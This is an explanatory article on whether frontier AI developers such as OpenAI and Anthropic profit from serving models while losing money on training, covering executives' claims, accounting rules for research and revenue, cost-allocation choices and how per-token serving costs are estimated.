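# Whether AI developers' research spending hides profitable serving businesses, and how to read such claims

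## The claim and the accounting terms needed to read it

Companies that develop large AI models, such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, spend heavily on computing capacity ("compute"), which they buy as chips, leased equipment or cloud services. They use it mainly for training and serving. Training is the computation that produces a model, including later rounds that refine it. Serving, also called inference, is running a finished model to answer users' requests. In 2025 both companies had billions of dollars of revenue and still lost money. Their chief executives gave much the same explanation, that finished models earn money but developing the next ones costs more than the finished ones earn.

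This explanation comes in three versions, which people often treat as a single claim. The first is that serving is profitable. The second is that the company as a whole would be profitable if it did not pay for training. The third is that each model earns back its own development cost. One version can be true of a company while another is false, so the exact wording matters.

### What the executives said

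Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made two of the claims at a dinner with reporters in San Francisco on 14 August 2025, a week after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We're profitable on inference. If we didn't pay for training ..."

The first sentence compares what customers pay with what it costs to answer them. The second leaves out one cost but counts all the others, including salaries, marketing and offices. Altman then added that OpenAI "will be always training the next thing", though he thought it could probably run at a profit and stay ahead if it had to. This last claim is bolder still, because it concerns what the company could do rather than what its books contain.

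The dinner was on the record, and OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, attended. It was also loud, and Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* relies on handwritten notes where a phone missed parts of the conversation. A third-hand account suggests that Lightcap was less sure than Altman. Hacker News user 827a wrote that the hosts of the podcast Hard Fork described Altman turning to Lightcap for confirmation and hearing only that the company was close. This is a listener's paraphrase and deserves little weight. In a more useful reply, another user pointed out that a company can take in far more from inference than it spends on inference and still make a loss, even with training excluded.

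Altman made a softer version of the claim on the Big Technology Podcast in December 2025. Search Engine Journal quotes him as saying that if OpenAI weren't growing its training costs by so much, "we would be profitable way, way earlier". He removes only the growth in training costs, and "earlier" could still be in the future. Stan Ventures misreported the remark as saying that OpenAI would already be profitable.

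The per-model version of the claim comes mainly from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In mid-2025, on Stripe cofounder John Collison's interview show Cheeky Pint, he described a developer whose models each bring in twice what they cost to train, while the company loses more every year because each successor costs ten times as much. He concluded that "if every model was a company, the model, in this example, is actually profitable." He called this a "cartoonish cartoon example", and he assumed that serving costs were low enough for each model to make a profit. When Collison suggested that models pay for themselves in nine to twelve months, Amodei declined to make "any specific claims", but said that model by model the business "looks very viable".

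He had made all three claims in a single answer on the Big Technology Podcast (2025), released on 30 July. He said that running the model was "actually already fairly profitable", that a company that stopped investing in the next model would have "probably a viable business with the existing models", and that every model was profitable even though every company was unprofitable every year. He also said there that he was not claiming that his numbers were Anthropic's. The Decoder simplified the last claim to say that "the company" is unprofitable every year. This small change makes a thought experiment about the industry sound like a disclosure about one firm.

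Amodei repeated the idea in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered for *Fortune*. The interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, contains the shortest version of the idea: "Each model makes money, but the company loses money." The numbers were again stylised. Patel objected that training the next model is a large part of what a leading developer does, and Amodei agreed.

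In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) separate the versions of the claim by what they measure: the margin on running models, the margin after staff and marketing but before research, and the profit over a model's whole life. They also attribute the per-model claim to both executives, although Altman claimed less than that at the dinner.

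According to *OpenAI vs Anthropic*, AI After Hours' summary of *Wall Street Journal* reporting, OpenAI and Anthropic both present their profits to investors in two ways, with and without what they call "compute for research".

### What a frontier developer sells and what it pays for

A frontier developer is a company whose models are among the most capable available. It has three main ways of charging for them.

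A subscription lets a person or an office use a chat or coding application for a flat monthly fee. Because the fee does not depend on usage, one subscriber can cost far more to serve than another on the same plan. Alex Kantrowitz, the host of the Big Technology Podcast, asked Amodei about a developer who paid $200 a month and got use that would have cost $6,000 at Anthropic's metered prices. Amodei answered that Anthropic had just tightened its limits and was not losing money.

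With metered access, a business connects its own software to the model through a programming interface, or API, and pays by the amount of text the model reads and writes. Amodei said in the same interview that most of Anthropic's sales came this way.

Developers also sell through the marketplaces of large cloud companies. Sacra, a research firm, lists Amazon's Bedrock platform as one way for programmers to reach Claude, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, notes that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all resell Anthropic's models while also renting it compute. Developers may record these sales in two ways, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* singles out the choice as important for valuing Anthropic. If a customer pays 10 and the cloud company keeps 1, the developer may record revenue of 10 and a cost of 1, or revenue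 of 9. The choice changes the developer's revenue and margins but not its profit.

Advertising is a smaller and newer source of revenue. OpenAI had begun showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users by January 2026, while Anthropic has no plan to sell any.

On the cost side, the developer pays for the compute that serves its paying customers. It also pays for the compute that serves free users, who bring in little or no revenue directly. A company can count free use as a cost of delivering its product or as marketing, and the choice affects how profitable serving appears. The developer also pays for the training runs that produce new models and for the experiments that precede them, many of which never lead to a product. Staff are another cost, paid partly in shares. The remaining costs are ordinary marketing, offices and lawyers.

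### An income statement, line by line

An income statement starts with revenue, the money a company earns from sales, and subtracts its costs in a fixed order. A hypothetical developer, for example, might start with revenue of $10 billion.

| Line | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 |
| Cost of revenue | −4 |
| Gross profit | 6 |
| Research and development expense | −6 |
| Other operating costs | −1 |
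| Operating result | −1 |

Cost of revenue is what the company records as the direct cost of delivering what it sold. For an AI developer, this is mostly the compute for serving. Subtracting it from revenue leaves a gross profit of 6. The gross margin is gross profit as a share of revenue, here 60%. Sevilla and colleagues give 60% to 80% as typical of software companies, so by this measure the invented developer resembles an ordinary software company.

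Research and development expense includes the cost of training, experiments and research staff. Other operating costs include marketing and administration. After subtracting both, the company has an operating result of −1, a loss.

The result before research is the operating result with the whole research and development expense added back. Here that is −1 plus 6, or +5. A standard income statement doesn't include this figure, so the reader has to calculate it. It is the closest match to Altman's "if we didn't pay for training", but a loose one, because training is only part of research. If 2 of the 6 went on training runs and the other 4 on experiments and salaries, removing training alone would raise the result from −1 to only +1. A speaker who says "training" may mean training runs alone or all research.

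The claim is also imprecise because the +5 is calculated from a past year, when the company was paying for research and customers bought from it while that research was under way. It is not a forecast of what the company would earn after stopping the research.

To check the per-model claim, we need to know what it cost to develop the model now on sale, which this statement doesn't show. Most of the research expense of 6 is for a model that hasn't been released yet. A model's lifetime profit is the revenue it earns while on sale, minus the costs of serving and developing it. For simplicity, suppose the developer sells one model for exactly one year, earns all of its revenue from that model, and paid all of the model's development costs the year before.

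| Invented company | Cost of developing the model on sale | Other operating costs | Gross profit | Result before research | Lifetime profit of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above, with a cheap model | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Same, with an expensive model | 8 | 1 | 6 | 5 | −2 |
| Cheap model, heavy marketing | 3 | 7 | 6 | −1 | 3 |

Serving is equally profitable in all three rows. In the row with the expensive model, the company would make a healthy profit if research spending were excluded, but the model never earns back its development cost. In the row with heavy marketing, the model does earn back its development cost, but the company loses money even with research excluded, because marketing costs more than the gross profit.

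If a company sells only the use of its models, and serving them costs more than customers pay, neither of the other two claims can be true for the same period. Both therefore require profitable serving. But showing that a developer makes money on inference doesn't prove either of them, so profitable serving is the weakest of the three claims.

### Operating result, net result and cash

"Profitable" can also refer to different measures in a company's accounts. The operating result is revenue minus all operating costs, including research. The net result also includes interest, taxes and changes in the value of financial instruments, such as notes that lenders can convert into shares. When a young company's value jumps, those notes become worth more, and the company books the increase as a loss although no money has left it. Cash flow tracks money as it arrives and leaves. A customer who pays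 for a year in advance adds to cash at once but to revenue month by month. Shares given to staff count as an expense but use no cash. A company that buys its own chips pays straight away but spreads the expense over several years. These measures can differ greatly. For the first half of 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives Anthropic a net loss of about $80 billion, an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion, which omits some costs such as share-based pay, and $3.93 billion of cash coming in from operations.

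### Why the answer matters

The question has become pressing for investors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public, is dated 26 October, and Tully put the company's expected value at $1.8 to $2 trillion. That valuation depends on profits many years away. Sevilla and colleagues point out that investors in fast-growing technology firms commonly accept early losses. Evidence that models already cover their own costs would make those losses easier to accept. The operating result alone is an unreliable guide because it can change sharply between quarters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third. Revenue was still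 rising at the time, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

Customers have more at stake in the serving claim. A business that has built its software around a model at today's price needs to know whether that price covers the cost of the service. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* argues that it often does not, and that developers in effect lose money on every complex query. Altman's "profitable on inference" could still be true on average, if simpler queries and better-paying customers make up for those losses. Developers that serve models at a loss have to raise prices, ration use or find cheaper ways to run them, while those that serve at a profit can hold prices for as long as someone else pays for research. May Habib, chief executive of the AI company Writer, told Axios that she expects stock-market listings to force prices up.

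The per-model claim matters most for forecasts of how long AI spending can keep growing. If each model returns more than it cost, a developer can put the proceeds towards the next one and use that record to borrow or raise the rest. Otherwise, it must keep persuading investors to cover the shortfall. Investors have been willing so far. Axios, citing the data firm Crunchbase, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took 74% of all venture capital in February 2026. But the sums ahead are larger. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the cost of the compute it has already agreed to buy. Developers have to order compute a year or two before they know what demand will be. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought compute expecting tenfold yearly growth could go bankrupt if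 that growth came a year late.

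## How research and serving costs are separated in the books

Subtracting research from a developer's costs is simple arithmetic once the company has decided which costs are research. Accounting rules fix when a company must record research as an expense, but they leave it far more discretion over which line of the income statement a cost goes on. For an AI developer, that discretion applies to billions of dollars, because the same chips can serve customers during the day and train a model at night.

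### When research reaches the income statement

A company can expense a cost, which means deducting all of it from profit in the period when the company incurs it. Or it can capitalise the cost, which means recording it as an asset, and then amortise it, which means deducting part of it from profit in each of several years. If a developer spends 6 on a model and expenses it, this year's profit falls by 6. If it capitalises the 6 and amortises it over three years, profit falls by 2 a year.

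The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes the accounting rules for American companies, has required them since the mid-1970s to expense research and development costs as they incur them. The board reasoned that nobody can reliably tell whether a project will pay off while it is still running. The rule is now codified as ASC 730. However, a company that buys chips with other possible uses records them as an asset and counts their depreciation as research expense while they are used for research. Renting cloud capacity for training therefore reduces profit immediately, while buying such chips reduces it over several years.

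Another American rule, ASC 350-40, covers software that a company builds for its own use and software that customers use over the internet without receiving a copy, such as ChatGPT and Claude. Under this rule a company expenses early planning, capitalises building and testing once management has committed the money and expects to finish, and expenses maintenance afterwards. In September 2025 FASB replaced these stages with a single test, compulsory for financial years beginning after 15 December 2027. A company starts to capitalise when it has committed the money and will probably complete the software. It fails the test while there is significant uncertainty about the development, for instance because the software depends on novel or unproven features. A frontier training run fits that description fairly well, so the rule gives little support for capitalising the model itself, though a company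 may still be able to capitalise a chat application or a billing system.

Most countries outside the United States use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board. Its rule on intangible assets, IAS 38, splits a project into a research phase, which the company must expense, and a development phase, which it must capitalise once it meets six conditions. The company must show that it can technically finish the asset, intends to do so, will be able to use or sell it, will probably earn money from it, has the resources to complete the work, and can measure the cost reliably. If it cannot tell the two phases apart, it must treat the whole project as research. Training is hard to fit into this scheme because experiments, data preparation and the main run feed into one another, and the developer often learns how good the model is only near the end. A later round of training that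 improves a model already on sale would meet the conditions more easily.

The developers whose figures are public have mostly expensed their training. Epoch AI compiled the spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, from the documents for their January 2026 stock-market listings. MiniMax had $314 million in expenses in the first nine months of 2025, including $142 million for research compute and $38 million for serving compute. Z.ai had $312 million in expenses in the first half of 2025, including $183 million for research compute and $9 million for serving compute. Both companies listed in Hong Kong, where issuers generally report under the international standards or a close local equivalent. IAS 38 might have let them record some of this spending as an asset, yet research compute was still the largest item in each company's expenses.

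Anthropic accounts for rented capacity in a similar way. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, explain that the company has mainly bought computing services from cloud providers and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now also leases equipment directly and spreads that cost over time. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, adds that the company's compute figures include training new models as well as serving customers. Anthropic's reported profits and losses are therefore what remains after subtracting most of its training costs.

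### Costs that could go on more than one line

When a company expenses everything in the same period, moving a cost from one line to another cannot change the operating result, but it can change gross margin and the result before research. Gross margin rises whenever a cost leaves cost of revenue, wherever it goes. The result before research rises only when a cost enters the research line, because that measure adds the whole line back. Moving a cost from serving to research therefore improves both of these figures, which executives like to quote.

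| Cost | Choice that raises gross margin | Effect of that choice on the result before research | Effect on the operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering free users | Book it as marketing | None | None |
| Model outputs generated for training | Book them as research | Raises it | None |
| Refining a model already on sale | Book it as research | Raises it | None, unless the company capitalises it |
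| Engineers who adapt a model for customers | Book them as marketing or research | Raises it only if research | None |
| Idle capacity | Book it as research or overhead | Raises it only if research | None |
| Clusters that switch between training and serving | Assign more of the cost to research | Raises it | None |

### Free users

Free use is the largest of these items for OpenAI. Suppose the invented company from the previous section, which has revenue of 10 and spends 4 on serving paying users, also spends 2 on serving free users. Its research still costs 6 and its other operating costs are still 1.

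| | Free use booked as marketing | Free use booked as cost of revenue | Free use booked as research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of revenue | −4 | −6 | −4 |
| Gross profit | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Research and development expense | −6 | −6 | −8 |
| Marketing and other operating costs | −3 | −1 | −1 |
| Operating result | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Gross margin | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Result before research | 3 | 3 | 5 |

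Whether free use is booked as marketing or as cost of revenue changes the gross margin by 20 percentage points but doesn't change anything else in the last three rows. The right-hand column shows a more aggressive choice. A developer could try to defend it by pointing out that conversations with free users supply training data, but those users would have received their answers whether or not the data was used for training.

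Sevilla and colleagues work from press reports that OpenAI spent more than $8 billion on inference in 2025, with about $4.5 billion going to paying users and the remaining 40% to 50% to free users. OpenAI's revenue for the year was about $13.1 billion, so its margin was roughly 66% counting only the cost of serving paying users. The reported margin was 33% with all inference included. Altman's remark that OpenAI was "profitable on inference" is true by either measure, but including free users cuts the margin by about half.

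Sevilla and colleagues also infer that OpenAI was booking free use as marketing in early 2025. The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's sales and marketing expense was $2 billion in the first half of that year, nearly double the total for 2024. But the site had earlier put the 2024 total at only $300 million. The two reports are consistent if the later one counted compute for free users and the earlier one did not. This inference is reasonable, though differences in how the site's sources treated staff shares or discounts could explain part of the gap.

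Comparisons between developers also go wrong when one gross margin includes free users and the other doesn't. Parekh's *AI: Diving into OpenAI vs Anthropic financial growth metrics* quotes The Information's figures from around the start of 2026. Anthropic had projected a gross margin of 40% for 2025 on its paying customers, and including free users would have lowered it to about 38%. OpenAI's projection of about 46% included both groups, and roughly 95% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid nothing. Comparing 40% with 46% therefore understates OpenAI's expected lead on paying customers. OpenAI's margin later turned out to be lower than projected, at 33%, the figure Sevilla and colleagues use.

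The cost of free use can be counted as marketing because free use works like a free sample. Some users later subscribe, and without the free service the company would have to find them another way. This argument is weaker when the company shows ads to free users, as OpenAI now does. The company is then also selling those users' attention to advertisers, so answering their questions is a direct cost of that revenue. A developer that sells advertising but still records the full cost of free use as marketing will report a gross margin that is too high.

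### Chips and staff that do both jobs

Part of training uses inference, the same computation as serving. In reinforcement learning, a common way of refining a model, the model attempts a task many times, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the model to favour attempts like those that scored well. Producing the attempts is inference, but it belongs under research in the accounts because no customer asked for them. The same is true of text that one model writes for another to learn from, and of the answers a model gives during testing before release. A news report's figure for "inference spending" could include or exclude this work, and the difference grows as developers do more reinforcement learning.

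Improvements to a model after release are harder to classify. ASC 730 excludes from research and development both routine, ongoing work to refine an existing product and work to adapt a product to a particular customer's needs as part of ordinary business. An update that corrects a model's tone or fixes a fault looks like routine refinement, while training that teaches it a new skill looks like research. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 while GPT-5 was its flagship, and an accountant could argue for either label. The choice affects the claim that a developer would be profitable without research. If customers would leave without the updates, the updates are a running cost of the current business, and a company that classifies them as research leaves out that cost when it calculates its profit without research.

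Staff costs raise the same problem as chip costs. Customer support belongs in cost of revenue. The salary of an engineer who spends a month connecting a model to a bank's software could belong there too if the bank pays for the work, or in marketing if the aim is to win the contract. If the engineer also brings back problems for the next model to solve, some of the salary might go to research.

Outsiders have to guess how costs are split between research and serving. To estimate the cost of running OpenAI's products between August and December 2025, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that 40% of staff cost went to operations, matching the share of compute that went to inference. That put staff cost for operations at about $1.2 billion, most of it in shares. On their inputs, raising that share of staff cost by ten percentage points would move about $0.3 billion from research to operations, or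 5% of the period's $6 billion revenue. They estimated OpenAI's margin before research at close to zero, so a modest error in this assumption could change its sign.

Idle and shared capacity involve more money. A developer needs enough chips for its busiest hour, and many of them serve no customers at other times. For example, a company with revenue of 10 might pay 8 for a cluster of chips. Serving uses the cluster for 50% of the hours, research uses it for 30%, and it is idle for the remaining 20%. The idle hours cost 1.6.

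| Treatment of the idle hours | Cost assigned to serving | Cost assigned to research | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All charged to research | 4.0 | 4.0 | 60% |
| Shared in proportion to use | 5.0 | 3.0 | 50% |
| All charged to serving | 5.6 | 2.4 | 44% |

All three methods are defensible. The idle hours are a cost of serving if the company bought the extra chips so that customers would never have to wait, and a cost of research if it bought them for a training run that starts next month. A company might also argue that research should be charged very little for the quiet hours it fills, since the chips would otherwise sit idle. This would push gross margin below 50% even if no idle time were left to divide.

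A company that pays different prices for computing capacity must also choose how to split the cost between research and serving. Strauss and O'Reilly report that Anthropic usually contracts for capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but in the third quarter of 2026 it also bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices. Identical chips can therefore cost very different amounts per hour. If the company runs customers' requests on the cheap chips and experiments on the expensive ones, its gross margin looks better than if it charges an average price to both, even though the work and the total cost are the same.

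Anthropic's filing does not separate research costs from serving costs. It reports compute and infrastructure as a single expense, which was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Sacra's *Anthropic* notes that the ratio of revenue to this expense does not establish a gross margin, because the expense covers more than serving. The ratio does set a lower limit. Revenue in the same half-year was $16.3 billion, so 45% of it would have remained even if all the compute had gone to serving. If half had gone to research, 73% would have remained. Both figures are before the cloud partners take their share. Strauss and O'Reilly complain that the filing omits how much text the models processed for customers and how much of the contracted capacity was in use, either of which would narrow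 the range.

The two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, separate research compute from serving compute, so it is easy to calculate their margins on serving. By Epoch AI's figures, MiniMax kept about 28% of its revenue after paying for serving compute, and Z.ai kept about 67%. Their revenue in the periods covered was $53 million and $27 million respectively, tiny compared with that of OpenAI and Anthropic, so their margins are a poor guide to other developers' margins.

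### Sales through cloud partners

When a cloud company resells a developer's model, the developer has to decide whether it or the cloud company made the sale. Under ASC 606, the American revenue standard, the answer depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. The company that controls the service is the principal and records the full price as revenue. A company that only arranges for another to provide the service is the agent and records only its own share. Signs of control include being responsible to the customer for the service, setting the price, and bearing the loss if capacity goes unsold.

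A principal then has to record the partner's cut somewhere in its accounts. Suppose a customer pays 10 through a cloud marketplace, the cloud company keeps 3, and the developer spends 4 on serving.

| How the developer records the sale | Revenue | Cost of revenue | Marketing | Profit on the sale | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: own share only | 7 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 43% |
| Principal, partner's cut in cost of revenue | 10 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 30% |
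| Principal, partner's cut in marketing | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 60% |

One contract can therefore produce a gross margin of 30%, 43% or 60%. The method in the last row gives the highest revenue and the highest margin. The Information's reporting, which Parekh reproduces, indicates that Anthropic uses this method. Anthropic records what the cloud partners' customers pay for Claude as revenue and the partners' share as a sales and marketing expense. It regards the cloud partners as distributors that do not control delivery of its models.

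OpenAI uses the agent method for sales through Microsoft's Azure cloud, and was recording only the 20% of those sales that it received. It treated Microsoft as the principal because Microsoft ran the Azure service and held exclusive rights to use OpenAI's technology. So $100 of customer spending on an OpenAI model through Azure added $20 to OpenAI's revenue, while $100 spent on Claude in the same cloud added $100 to Anthropic's. If Microsoft also paid for the servers, OpenAI had almost no serving cost on its $20, which would have raised its gross margin slightly.

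The effect on OpenAI's total revenue seems modest. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, cites OpenAI's leaked accounts as showing $303 million in revenue from Microsoft in 2025. If all of it was OpenAI's 20% share of Azure's sales of its models, those sales were about $1.5 billion, and recording them in full would have raised OpenAI's revenue by about 9%. Some of the $303 million may have been for other things, which would make the increase smaller.

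For Anthropic the choice affects much more of the business. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Lorica, and Strauss and O'Reilly put the share at more than 40% after the third quarter. Anthropic does not disclose what it pays each partner. As an illustration, if the partners kept a fifth of these sales, recording them on the agent method would have cut first-half revenue by nearly 10%. It would also have changed any measure that uses revenue, including the ratio of revenue to compute that Anthropic's admirers cite as evidence of improving efficiency.

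### Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue

OpenAI also agreed to pay Microsoft about 20% of its revenue in return for Microsoft's investment and computing capacity, though Sevilla and colleagues note that neither company had publicly confirmed the rate. This is separate from the 20% of Azure sales that Microsoft paid OpenAI. According to the reporting Parekh quotes, OpenAI records revenue before deducting its payment to Microsoft.

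Sevilla and colleagues write that under American accounting rules, the share of revenue OpenAI pays Microsoft should in theory count as a cost of revenue. They leave it out of their gross margin because it divides OpenAI's profits between two owners and is not part of what it costs to run a model. That makes sense for their question of whether AI models can be profitable, but less sense for Altman's claim that OpenAI would be very profitable if it did not pay for training. OpenAI owes Microsoft the share whether or not it trains anything, so a test of his claim has to include it. For example, if a company has revenue of 10, serving costs of 4 and a revenue share of 2, counting the share lowers its gross margin from 60% to 40% and its profit before research spending by 2.

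Microsoft's accounts do not report OpenAI's revenue-share payment separately. *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI* (Prior, 2026) takes its figure from Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026. That figure combines the revenue share with everything else OpenAI buys from Microsoft, chiefly cloud computing. Revenue from OpenAI then rose to $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, according to the quarterly filing cited in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). capefearadvisors report that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue in 2025 went to Microsoft, but that total could include server bills, the revenue share or both. At a rate of 20%, the revenue share would have come to about $2.6 billion in 2025.

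*Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reports that Microsoft and OpenAI revised their agreement again in July 2026, and that Microsoft gave up its exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Both 20% rates come from reporting that predates this revision, so they suit the 2025 accounts better than any forecast. The revision also removes one of OpenAI's two reasons for treating Microsoft as the principal in Azure sales. The other reason, that Microsoft runs the service, could still be enough to justify that treatment. If OpenAI's auditors decided it wasn't, OpenAI's reported revenue would jump even if its sales to customers hadn't changed.

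### Spreading research over the years in which it earns

Expensing research at once makes a fast-growing developer look less profitable than its current models may be, because the cost of developing next year's models is deducted from this year's profit. Adding all research spending back overstates profit, because it treats the models on sale as if they had cost nothing to develop. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University known for his work on valuing companies, teaches a procedure between the two, which restates the accounts as if the company had capitalised and amortised its research.

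1. Choose a life for the research, meaning the number of years for which it goes on earning after the company has paid for it.
2. Collect the research expense for the current year and for each earlier year within that life.
3. Calculate the year's amortisation. With a life of *n* years and equal yearly charges, this is the sum of the previous *n* years' research divided by *n*. The current year's spending bears no charge yet.
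4. Add the current year's research expense to the operating result and subtract the amortisation.
5. Add up the research that the company has not yet amortised, and count this total as an asset when measuring the capital invested in the business.

If R₀ is this year's research expense and R₁ to Rₙ are those of the *n* years before it, the fourth step gives:

Adjusted operating result = operating result + R₀ − (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) / n

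The invented company as first described, without free users, had research expense of 6 and an operating result of −1 this year. In this example, its research cost 3 last year, 1.5 the year before and 0.75 the year before that. Testing a life shorter than a year requires quarterly research costs, which were 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 last year and 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0 this year.

| Assumed life of research | Charge to this year's profit | Adjusted operating result | Research asset at year end |
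|---|---|---|---|
| None (expensed at once) | 6.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Two quarters | 4.50 | 0.50 | 2.80 |
| One year | 3.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Two years | 2.25 | 2.75 | 7.50 |
| Three years | 1.75 | 3.25 | 8.50 |

If research never lost its value, the company would never have to charge any of its cost, and the final result in this table would be +5, equal to the result before research. An executive who quotes +5 as the profit of the existing business is in effect assuming that research keeps its value forever.

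All of the improvement comes from growth in research spending. If the company had also spent 6 in every earlier year, the annual amortisation would be 6 whatever useful life the reader chose, and the adjusted result would return to −1. The procedure can therefore show that a loss comes from rapid expansion, but it cannot turn a steady loss into a profit.

The weak point is the choice of useful life for the research. Damodaran's examples range from a couple of years to about ten, with the longest for drug companies with patents. Frontier models are superseded much faster. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests using the two-quarter row. But Sevilla and colleagues observe that the research behind GPT-5 probably also informs its successors, and such research can help generate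 revenue after the model that first used it is retired.

An analyst can allow for both by giving training runs a short life and the rest of research a longer one. If runs make up a third of the invented company's research spending in every period and last two quarters, while experiments and salaries last two years, the charge is 3.0 and the adjusted result is +2.0, the same as with a one-year life for everything. Few developers publish the split between runs and experiments, so the safest course is to calculate the result for several lives and check whether it stays positive at the shortest.

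## What it costs to serve a model and how outsiders estimate it

Metered customers pay by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. To know whether a metered price is profitable, we need to know what a token costs to process. That cost depends on the hourly price of a chip, the number of tokens the chip processes per second while it is working, and the share of paid hours it spends working.

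Cost per million tokens = (price per chip-hour × 1,000,000) / (3,600 × tokens per second × share of time in use)

A chip that costs $2 an hour, produces 1,000 tokens a second when in use, and is in use 50% of the time makes 1.8 million tokens an hour. A million tokens therefore cost $1.11. At a price of $5 per million, the developer keeps 78% of its revenue after paying for the chip. If use falls to 25%, the cost doubles to $2.22 and the developer keeps 56%.

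The formula gives an average cost, which can be far above the cost of one more request. Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline that has to pay for its leased aircraft whether or not the seats are full. Answering one more request on an otherwise idle chip costs little more than the electricity. An executive who says that each request makes money could mean only that the price exceeds this small extra cost, which is much easier than covering the full cost.

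### What makes a token cheap or expensive

The number of tokens per second varies most. A model writes one token at a time, and for each one the chip must move the model's parameters (the numbers set in training) from its memory to its arithmetic units. Moving them takes much longer than doing the arithmetic for a single user. Servers therefore handle many conversations in a batch, so that moving the parameters once yields a token for each one.

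Batch size is limited because each conversation needs its own cache of intermediate results, which saves the model from reprocessing the whole text at every step. The cache takes up memory, and the chip has to read it for each new token.

For example, a hypothetical chip has 80 gigabytes of memory and can move 4,000 gigabytes a second. It costs $2 an hour and is in use half the time. The model's parameters fill 40 gigabytes, so each step takes 10 milliseconds, plus a quarter of a millisecond for every gigabyte of cache.

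| Conversations in the batch | Cache per conversation | Tokens per second, each user | Tokens per second, whole chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 GB | 98 | 98 | $11.39 |
| 10 | 1 GB | 80 | 800 | $1.39 |
| 40 | 1 GB | 50 | 2,000 | $0.56 |
| 10 | 4 GB | 50 | 500 | $2.22 |

Serving 40 conversations at once instead of one cuts the cost per token by a factor of 20, but each user's answer arrives at about half the speed. A small service often can't fill its batches the way a busy one can, so running the same model on the same chip can cost it much more per token. In the last row, the conversations are four times as long, so only ten fit in memory and each token costs four times as much as in the row above.

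Reading input is cheaper than writing output because the chip can process thousands of tokens of a prompt at once. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that in February 2025 each of its eight-chip servers read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800. At $2 per chip-hour, that is about $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.30 per million output tokens. The input figure understates the cost of processing new text, since it counts tokens the server had already processed and could fetch from storage. Developers' prices have a similar gap. In spring 2026 Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.7, then its flagship.

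Caching earlier work matters most for agents, which are models that use tools such as a code editor to carry out long tasks. An agent typically sends its whole history back to the model at every step. If each of 50 steps adds 2,000 tokens, the final request is 100,000 tokens long, but the 50 requests total 2.55 million. With caching, the server has to process only the 100,000 new tokens. It still has to store the cache while the agent waits for a program to finish, and long histories make every output token more expensive, as in the table's last row.

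Model size affects both reading and writing. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model from 2026, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 50 billion per token. The number used per token, called the active parameters, determines the amount of arithmetic, while the total determines how much memory the model needs.

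Newer chips cost more per hour, but they lower the cost per token if their speed rises more than their price. If an Nvidia H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and a chip in the later GB200 system for $4.30, the newer chip costs 1.7 times as much. It can do about five times as much arithmetic if the model still works well with less precise numbers. Processing an input token then costs about two-thirds less. The saving on output tokens is harder to predict because it depends more on memory speed.

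### Engineering estimates

An outsider can estimate serving costs from a chip's speed and hourly price. The simplest estimate assumes that reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so a model with 50 billion active parameters needs 100 billion operations per token. A chip that actually achieves 1,000 trillion operations a second can read 10,000 tokens a second. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $0.056 per million tokens. A model with a trillion active parameters would cost 20 times as much, or about $1.11.

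Erdil's *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models the cost in much more detail, including arithmetic, memory speed, network speed between chips and communication delays. It searches over batch sizes and ways of splitting a language model across chips to find the fastest possible output at each cost per token. On the resulting curve, the operator can't raise the speed without also raising the cost, so an estimate of cost per token means little unless it also gives the speed. The first three rows of the table above are a crude version of such a curve for one chip.

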